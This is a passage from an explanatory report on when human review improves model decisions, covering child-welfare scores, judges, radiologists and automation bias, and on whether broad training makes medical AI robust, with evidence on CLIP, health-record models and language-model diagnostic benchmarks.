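right answers after review = 70 + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and staff can overrule it. Every change they make either corrects an error or creates one. If they changed 20 answers at random, they would on average correct 6 and spoil 14, leaving 62 right. Their changes improve the total only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases they change, compared with 30% overall.

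The calculation changes if one error is worse than the other. Let q be the probability that the model is wrong about a patient it would send home. Admitting the patient is worthwhile if

q × harm of sending home a patient who needs a bed > (1 − q) × harm of an unnecessary admission

If the first harm is nine times the second, a doctor should overrule the model whenever q exceeds 10%. These overrides can help patients even if they reduce the share of correct decisions, so a hospital should count both kinds of error before criticising its doctors for overruling the model.

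### Child-welfare workers shown the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of whether people notice bad predictions. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some scores too low or too high.

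De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with those they did see. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the model's introduction. These are the results for cases in which workers saw a middling score, from 11 to 15:

| Score shown | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
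|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If workers had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The last column reflects a later decision by a social worker who had visited the family, so it is evidence that the extra investigations were mostly justified, not just that they matched the corrected score.

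Workers did less well with scores that were too high. When the model marked a case for mandatory investigation, they needed a supervisor's approval to close it. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked in error, so they were somewhat more willing to overrule a wrong mark. Some of the investigations of cases marked in error may still have been right, because the caller might have reported something the model could not take into account.

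The workers heard the call, could look up the records that had reached the model as zeros, and had learned the job before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages helped, but could not test them separately because they were studying past decisions. The study is good evidence that people can catch a calculation error when they have the correct data, but weaker evidence that they can catch a model's errors when they and the model start from the same record.

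### A test for what doctors know and an algorithm doesn't

Comparing a doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether the doctor has any extra knowledge. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain this with a model in which the outcome depends on recorded information X, unrecorded information U and noise:

Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm can use X but not U. The doctor can use both but considers only whether each is positive or negative. In a simplified version of the paper's example, without noise, Y = X + U, where X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 and U is −1 or 1, with every combination equally likely. The algorithm predicts X, and its squared error is always 1. The doctor predicts the sign of X plus the sign of U, which is exactly right when X is −1 or 1 but off by 2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 2. The algorithm is better on average, but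 if we know X, we can work out U from the doctor's prediction and then predict Y perfectly. Replacing the doctor with the algorithm would lose that information about U.

Their test checks whether doctors' decisions are related to outcomes among patients who look the same to the algorithm:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so.
2. Measure how well the doctors' decisions match the outcomes.
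3. For each pair, swap the two decisions with a probability of one half, then measure the match again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors probably used information that is not in the data.

For example, suppose that in each of ten pairs of patients, doctors admitted one and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. A doctor with no extra information has a 50% chance of admitting the right patient in each pair. The chance of getting at least nine of the ten pairs right by luck is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

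Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at a large academic hospital system. The standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge. But the test gave strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the score, so combining the two well could in principle be more accurate than using the score alone.

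The test does not identify the extra information or show how to use it. It may also give a false positive if the paired patients differ in ways that affect both the decision and the outcome, or if admission itself makes a patient more likely to receive the care that later counts as proof that he needed to be admitted. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions are related to students' later results after accounting for the administrative data. Here too, a relationship is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their help well, because it would also appear if the help simply worked.

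### Judges who overrule risk scores

Overrides are harder to evaluate when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a judge overrules a risk score and detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime or missed his court date. To address this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Some judges release many more defendants than others, but the defendants they see are similar on average. Outcomes under lenient judges therefore help estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained.

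One study found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

This fits the warning by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, though a minority of experts do know when to overrule a model. A court that recorded overrides could in theory identify those judges, but it would have to solve the same problem of missing outcomes.

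### Radiologists given predictions and patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a pre-registered experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The model did not have the history.

Clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the model's predictions did not. The revised version from August 2026 reports the same findings. They are consistent with the argument that a doctor's most useful contribution is information the model lacks. They also show that a good second opinion is not enough if the doctor combines it badly with her own.

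Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. One was giving the model's prediction too little weight. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the image. The model's evidence favours it by 9 to 1, and the radiologist's own, independent evidence is 2 to 1 against it. The correct combined odds are 9 to 2, or 82%. A radiologist who treats the model's 9 to 1 as if it were 3 to 1 gets odds of 3 to 2, or 60%.

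The other mistake was treating the two opinions as independent when both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist and a model each give odds of 4 to 1 because of the same shadow, the model's agreement adds no evidence, and the right probability remains 80%. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. A radiologist who combines them this way becomes too confident when the model agrees with her, even if she generally gives it too little weight.

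The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case either to the model or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the model's prediction. The MASAI breast-screening trial used a less strict version of this approach, in which radiologists also saw the model's marks.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Specialists can also miss things they would easily see if they were looking for them. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

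All the radiologists could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the scan again and asked about it. They had missed it while searching for small, round, pale spots, which a dark gorilla doesn't resemble. A control group without medical training also missed it, so expertise didn't cause the error, but it didn't prevent it either.

A nodule-detecting network would not have reported the gorilla either, but radiologists, unlike the network, have the knowledge to recognise it and can do so if another task isn't taking up their attention. If a hospital asks radiologists to check a model's work by confirming or rejecting the nodules it has marked, they may be less likely to notice a broken rib or a liver tumour than if they had read the scan from the start.

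### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by ordering an unnecessary biopsy. The Tempe operator's inattention resembled an omission error.

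In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested commission errors with a general-purpose language model. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from the model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases. These doctors had a mean diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no such errors.

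Training therefore did not protect the doctors from plausible wrong advice. But the trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient. It also does not show whether they would have done better without advice, because both groups received some.

Experience offers some protection against being misled by a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

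These results are compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give a model too little weight, because a radiologist can discount good predictions in general and still accept a few bad ones. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that inaccurate predictions worsened the radiologists' performance. Years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from the model, which is a reason for caution about the mammography result.

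De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task may matter. Most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks where someone could check the answer at the time, such as reading a cockpit display. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, appears mainly in forecasts of what people will do, where even a good model makes many visible mistakes. The radiologists who discounted correct predictions do not fit this pattern, since they were making diagnoses. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research linking automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and showing that people rely less blindly on a system when they have to answer for their decisions.

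### When a human check can work

A human check is most useful when the person has information the model lacks. The child-welfare workers heard the calls, and the emergency doctors could talk to their patients. A radiologist who sees only the same X-ray as the model can still help, because people and networks tend to fail on different images, but she cannot find out that the patient takes steroids.

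The person also needs enough time to use that information. Waymo's remote staff ran out of time during the San Francisco power cut. In a car, a few seconds may be enough for someone already watching the road, but probably not for someone who first has to look up and work out what is happening.

Finally, the person needs a specific **reason to doubt** the output. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a model's errors but also spoils 2% of its right answers:

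| Cases reviewed | Model's errors | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 5% wrong | 50 | 30 | 19 | 11 more right |
| 1,000 cases, 2% wrong | 20 | 12 | 20 | 8 fewer right |
| 100 flagged cases, 30% wrong | 30 | 18 | 1 | 17 more right |

The same reviewer who reduces errors when a model is wrong 5% of the time adds errors when the model is more accurate. Reviewing only the 100 cases that the model flags as unfamiliar or uncertain gives the largest gain, with a tenth of the work of a full review. This gain depends on whether the flags catch the model's errors, which detectors often fail to do, and whether the reviewer is as accurate on hard cases as on ordinary ones.

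Hospitals can also have doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, so that a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. The extra step takes time, so a busy department might use it only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

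Staff may get worse at catching a model's errors as they get used to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether call workers who had never done the job without a score would be as good at spotting a wrong one. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that even experienced staff can lose skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a model to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When doctors worked without the model, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

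## Whether training on broader data removes the problem

Training on much broader data might prevent many of these failures in two ways. First, if the data include children, new scanners and rare diseases, the model will encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs than a narrow model would. Second, textbooks state that steroids suppress fever, so a model trained on text could apply that fact to a patient even if no hospital's records had shown it.

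Training on broader data can help a model handle unfamiliar inputs and can give it common-sense knowledge, but each benefit needs separate evidence. For example, a network trained on X-rays from every kind of scanner may still have no information about steroids, and a language model that can explain steroids may misread an image.

### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary cases usually does better on shifted ones too, so a high score on unusual images doesn't prove that the model is better at handling the shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

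effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on the standard test)

The function β predicts a network's accuracy on shifted images from its standard score, based on many networks with ordinary training. If networks that score 76% on the standard test usually score 25% on sketches, then a network that scores 76% on the standard test and 60% on sketches has an effective robustness of 35 percentage points. Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for improving robustness did not add effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which still left large gaps in accuracy.

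The best-known gain came a year later from CLIP, OpenAI's network trained on captioned images from the internet. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on the labels of the test dataset. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared it with a standard network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

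| Test images | Standard network (ResNet-101) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that had fooled a similar standard network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because researchers had picked those photographs for a standard network's mistakes. The other rows don't have this problem.

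CLIP lost part of its advantage when the researchers fitted it to ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. A hospital that adapts a broad model to its own patients could similarly make it more accurate for those patients but no more accurate elsewhere.

### Whether diverse data explains CLIP's gain

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five explanations for its robustness: the amount of training data, the diversity of that data, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases to classify images, and the loss function. They concluded that diversity was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing.

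This leaves open whether CLIP learned to handle unfamiliar images or had seen similar ones. A network trained on both photographs and sketches looks very robust on sketches when compared with networks trained only on photographs, but new sketches resemble its training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. When they also accounted for accuracy on test sets that matched the training data of CLIP-like models, those models' gains in effective robustness shrank.

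Experiments that removed images from the training data gave mixed results. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues deleted the training images most like the test images, and accuracy mostly stayed high. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), members of the same group trained CLIP models only on natural photographs, with no drawings or other renditions. They found that much of CLIP's success on renditions had depended on seeing renditions in training.

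The later experiment is more relevant to a hospital because it removes a whole kind of image rather than the closest matches. It suggests that broad training helps mainly with the kinds of input the data cover. This is a large practical benefit, since a broad dataset may include most scanners in use, but broad training offers less protection against a scanner released next year.

### Models pretrained on health records

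Developers have applied the same idea to patient records. They pretrain a network to predict the next event, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, in millions of records, and then fit it to a particular task with far fewer labels. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records*, took a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it at a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. After further pretraining on local records, it needed less than 1% of the labelled examples to match a conventional model trained on all of them. Pretraining therefore made the model easier to adapt, but the new hospitals still had to supply data.

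In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained a model called Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 British volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases. The model was only slightly less accurate when they tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. But it had also learned quirks of the British data, including links between a disease and the source that had recorded it. For example, it predicted a higher risk of blood poisoning for people with any hospital records, partly because nearly all recorded cases came from hospitals.

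The largest of these efforts, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), used records of 118 million patients from Epic's research database. Without training for any particular task, its models generally matched or beat task-specific ones on 78 tasks, and bigger models did better. The test patients came from the same database, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a health system outside it.

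*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that general internet text was a poor substitute for hospital data. Without task-specific training, language models had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.72 on four of five tasks, such as predicting readmission. When all the models were fine-tuned, a small one that had also been pretrained on notes from one New York health system outperformed general models up to 70 times its size, and it transferred to a second health system. But Zhang and Li's 2026 comparison found no robustness advantage from masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a record.

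More records cannot correct a pattern that every hospital shares, such as the low recorded death rate of asthmatics with pneumonia. Training on text can help, because medical guidelines describe asthma as a danger. A language model trained on those guidelines could flag the pattern as suspect, provided that it applies this information to the records.

### New puzzles

The strongest evidence that general-purpose models can now handle unfamiliar problems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the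 model's moves back to the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its working context.

A lookup table of past games could not produce such a result on hidden games, so the result counts against the claim that these models only repeat what they have seen. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses also shows that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. A hospital that changes how it feeds records to a language model should therefore repeat its tests.

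A player of these games can try a move, see the effect at once and start again after a mistake, but a doctor can't give a patient the wrong drug to find out what it does. The games also have fixed rules and let the player discover everything needed to win, while a patient's record may leave out the deciding fact. A model that is good at exploring might ask the patient for that fact, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether it would.

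### Familiar riddles with altered facts

Broad training can also create a new kind of shortcut. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some language models still answered that the surgeon was his mother, according to Mount Sinai's press release *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions*.

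The researchers also altered a standard ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version the parents had already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding them as if they had refused. The press release does not name the models or give error rates, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

In these cases the prompt contained the deciding fact, so the models did not lack any knowledge. The wording was very close to a riddle that appears many times on the internet, but the riddle's usual answer was wrong for the new version. A narrow model trained on hospital records could not have made this mistake, because it would never have seen the riddle.

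### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same weakness in exam questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of US licensing exams, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. These are the results for three of the six models:

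| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on how much each one lost. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

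A model that reasoned about the medicine could still have done worse on the altered questions, though Bedi and colleagues argue that it would have done equally well on both versions. Exam writers rarely make "none of the above" the correct answer, so an examinee who is unsure has good reason to avoid it. The altered question is also harder, because the examinee has to reject every other option instead of recognising a good answer. The study did not give the questions to doctors, who might have lost some points too. But a loss of 38 points is hard to explain by caution alone.

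Newer models do much better. In a similar test by Afrasyab (2026), reported in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option on 12% of 100 questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6%. This test was easier than the earlier one because Afrasyab told the models that the right answer might not be listed. But a few of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable, since Bedi and colleagues' clinician had rejected 32 of 100 altered questions.

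Another alteration tested whether models recognise the set of answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers withheld the images that questions required. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should have made the right answer easier to pick out, but accuracy fell to 20.0%. GPT-5 had apparently relied on learned associations between questions and their usual options. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest answer without the image, the models became 5 to 8 points more likely to choose the option marked as correct.

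### Noticing that information is missing

Real patients don't provide a list of answers to choose from, so Afrasyab also tested free conversation. He took 50 health conversations from a public benchmark and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would point out that something was missing, ask a question or give a qualified answer. He tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and had the same four models grade the replies.

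The result depended on who graded the replies. In a sample of 50, the models judged 24% overconfident, while two independent clinicians judged 30% and 48% overconfident. The models also tended to grade replies from their own developer more generously, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was overall.

The deletions were crude. Of the 33 shortened messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious sign that text is missing, and 14 could still be answered. Among the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, the clinicians' figures were 32% and 54%. Afrasyab, who works for a company, decided which questions had lost important information, so the result needs to be replicated independently. It does suggest that strong models from 2026 still answer many incomplete questions as if nothing were missing.

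### When the supplied text contradicts what a model has learned

A hospital can give a language model the patient's notes or the latest guideline, but this helps only if the model uses the text where it conflicts with its training. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, tested this with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They paired each question with web documents that gave the right answer and others that gave the wrong one, making 920 test cases. The table shows accuracy for three of the models:

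| Documents supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3-8B (the same model with medical training) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct | 70.0% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect | 37.8% | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| Both, correct one first | 59.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Both, correct one last | 54.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

When Llama started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer in 66.5% of cases even when given a correct document, compared with 38.3% for Meditron. The researchers conclude that both models fail more often by keeping a wrong answer they had learned than by following a misleading document. This is true only if each failure is measured as a share of the cases where it could occur. Llama was wrong at the start in 22.1% of cases, so it kept a wrong answer in about 15% of all cases, but an incorrect document turned a right answer into a wrong one in 40.3%.

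Keeping a wrong learned answer despite a correct document was also mainly a problem with the small models. GPT-4o was wrong in 22.5% of cases without a document and in 2.5% with a correct one, so it kept at most a ninth of its wrong answers. It was more sensitive to the order of the documents, which changed its accuracy by 13 points.

The test has two further limits. The prompt instructed the models to answer from the document, so a model that repeated an incorrect document was following instructions. The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored close to what all three models scored without documents.

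Stronger models remain easy to mislead. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false but authoritative statements to medical questions and varied how long the models reasoned:

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy without misleading text | Success rate of misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% |
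| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Increased to medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly harder to mislead but made the Gemini models easier to mislead. A model that reasons at length from a false premise can reach a well-argued wrong answer. These results imply a trade-off for hospitals, because a model that accepts every correction from the notes will also accept a copying error.

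### Early diagnosis in 29 cases

Doctors begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and use it to decide which tests to order. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment.

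Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital system's press release, reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. These two figures appear to come from different scoring rules. A question could have several correct options, and the failure rate counted any answer that missed one of them or included a wrong one. The abstract, which Science-Based Medicine quotes, gives failure rates by this rule for both steps. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD gives approximate scores with partial credit:

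| Step | Average score with partial credit | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | About 75% | 0–10% |
| Final diagnosis | About 85–95% | 61–91% |

Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the rest. It gets all eight right in 0.75⁸, or 10%, of attempts. If a final diagnosis requires only one such judgement, the same model gets it right 75% of the time. Much of the contrast in the press release may therefore come from the length of the lists. When partial credit was given, the models were still weaker on differentials, but only by 10 to 20 points.

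Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a tendency to settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't show this, because a missing diagnosis and an extra one count the same. In an interview with Medical Economics, *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), the study's corresponding author, Marc Succi, also worried about the opposite error, in which a model delays a stroke patient's care by pursuing diagnoses that should not be on the list. He added that models cannot reason from limited information as a doctor can, but no doctors took the test.

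The study also introduced a combined score, PrIME-LLM, calculated by plotting a model's accuracy in five domains on a five-sided chart and measuring the area inside. The scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider range than the 0.81 to 0.90 for plain accuracy. Most of the extra spread comes from the geometry, since a model with the same accuracy a in all five domains scores a². Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

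Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, praised the study's design in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. She also pointed out that medical students had done the grading, that the combined score was new and that the models might have seen the cases in training. The researchers had switched off web search and, in models that had a setting for it, extended reasoning, so a hospital that used the same models with those features could get better results.

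### A different result in an emergency department

Another 2026 study found that a language model's advantage over doctors was largest when information was scarcest. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians worked from the same records, and reviewers graded the answers without knowing who had written them. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, gives the share of patients for whom each put the correct diagnosis first:

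| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician. The difference is small, but it conflicts with the claim that language models fail whenever information is limited. The two studies measured different things, so a model can often name the right diagnosis first, as in Boston, and still seldom select exactly the options in an answer key.

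Other experiments in the Boston study had the opposite scoring problem from Rao and colleagues'. allenlimd objected that the scoring rewarded long lists, because a correct diagnosis earned full credit anywhere on the list and most unnecessary tests lost no points. On one set of cases, an early version of o1 listed the right diagnosis first in 66.3% and in its top ten in 81.2%. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". A fair score would deduct points for each unnecessary test in proportion to its risk and cost.

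The emergency patients were real, but o1 read only text written by clinicians, who had already used their background knowledge to decide what was worth recording. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that the result validates the models' diagnostic performance on real clinical data but does not show that deploying them improves care. He said that a doctor also examines the patient, hears hesitation in a voice and calls other people for information.

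### Lacking knowledge and failing to apply it

General-purpose models now have most of the medical knowledge that exams test. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Models score lower when they have to apply this knowledge to a case. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on case descriptions the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 points.

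Reasoning models narrow this gap on some kinds of question. *MediQAl*, a French medical question set, separates questions that test understanding from those that need several steps of reasoning. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, ordinary models scored 5.5 points lower on the reasoning questions than on the understanding questions, while reasoning models scored 2.2 points lower. On open-ended questions, the gap was more than 7 points for both types of model.

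A hospital can test for the two faults separately. For the woman with pneumonia who takes steroids, it could ask a model whether steroids suppress fever. If the model gets this wrong, it lacks the knowledge. If it answers correctly but still treats her normal temperature as reassuring, it has failed to apply the fact. In that case, a prompt that asks how each of her drugs affects her symptoms might fix the error, whereas training on more medical text might not. If the prompt leaves out the steroid, neither fault explains the error. A third problem is failing to use all of the evidence provided, as when radiology models rely on the clinical text and neglect the image.

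### New cases and contaminated tests

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, is a serious risk for models trained on much of the internet. Suppose 40% of a test's questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 70% of the rest. It scores 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, but a hospital using the model should expect 70% on new cases.

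The MSD Manual cases and MedQA questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. This could have raised the final-diagnosis scores in the study by Rao and colleagues, but it can't explain the low scores for differential diagnosis, since having seen the answers should have helped there too.

Contamination can make a model look worse than it is when the test uses altered versions of questions it has memorised. Suppose a model gets 95% of memorised questions right and 80% of new ones, but only 60% of memorised questions whose correct answer has been changed, because it sometimes repeats the old answer. The drop from the original to the altered versions is 35 points, but neither score is a good estimate of the 80% the model would achieve on new patients, whose cases are not near-copies of a famous text. The altered riddles and exam questions therefore show that a model can repeat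 a memorised answer despite the facts in a prompt, but they may exaggerate how often this would happen in a clinic.

To measure performance on new cases, researchers need questions of similar difficulty that no model has seen. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated for each round of testing. Researchers can also use private hospital records, as the Boston emergency study did. That study also used a set of diagnostic cases whose creators had never released them, to prevent memorisation. On those cases, the early version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians using conventional resources, but the p-value of 0.055 was so close to the usual cut-off that the result is inconclusive.
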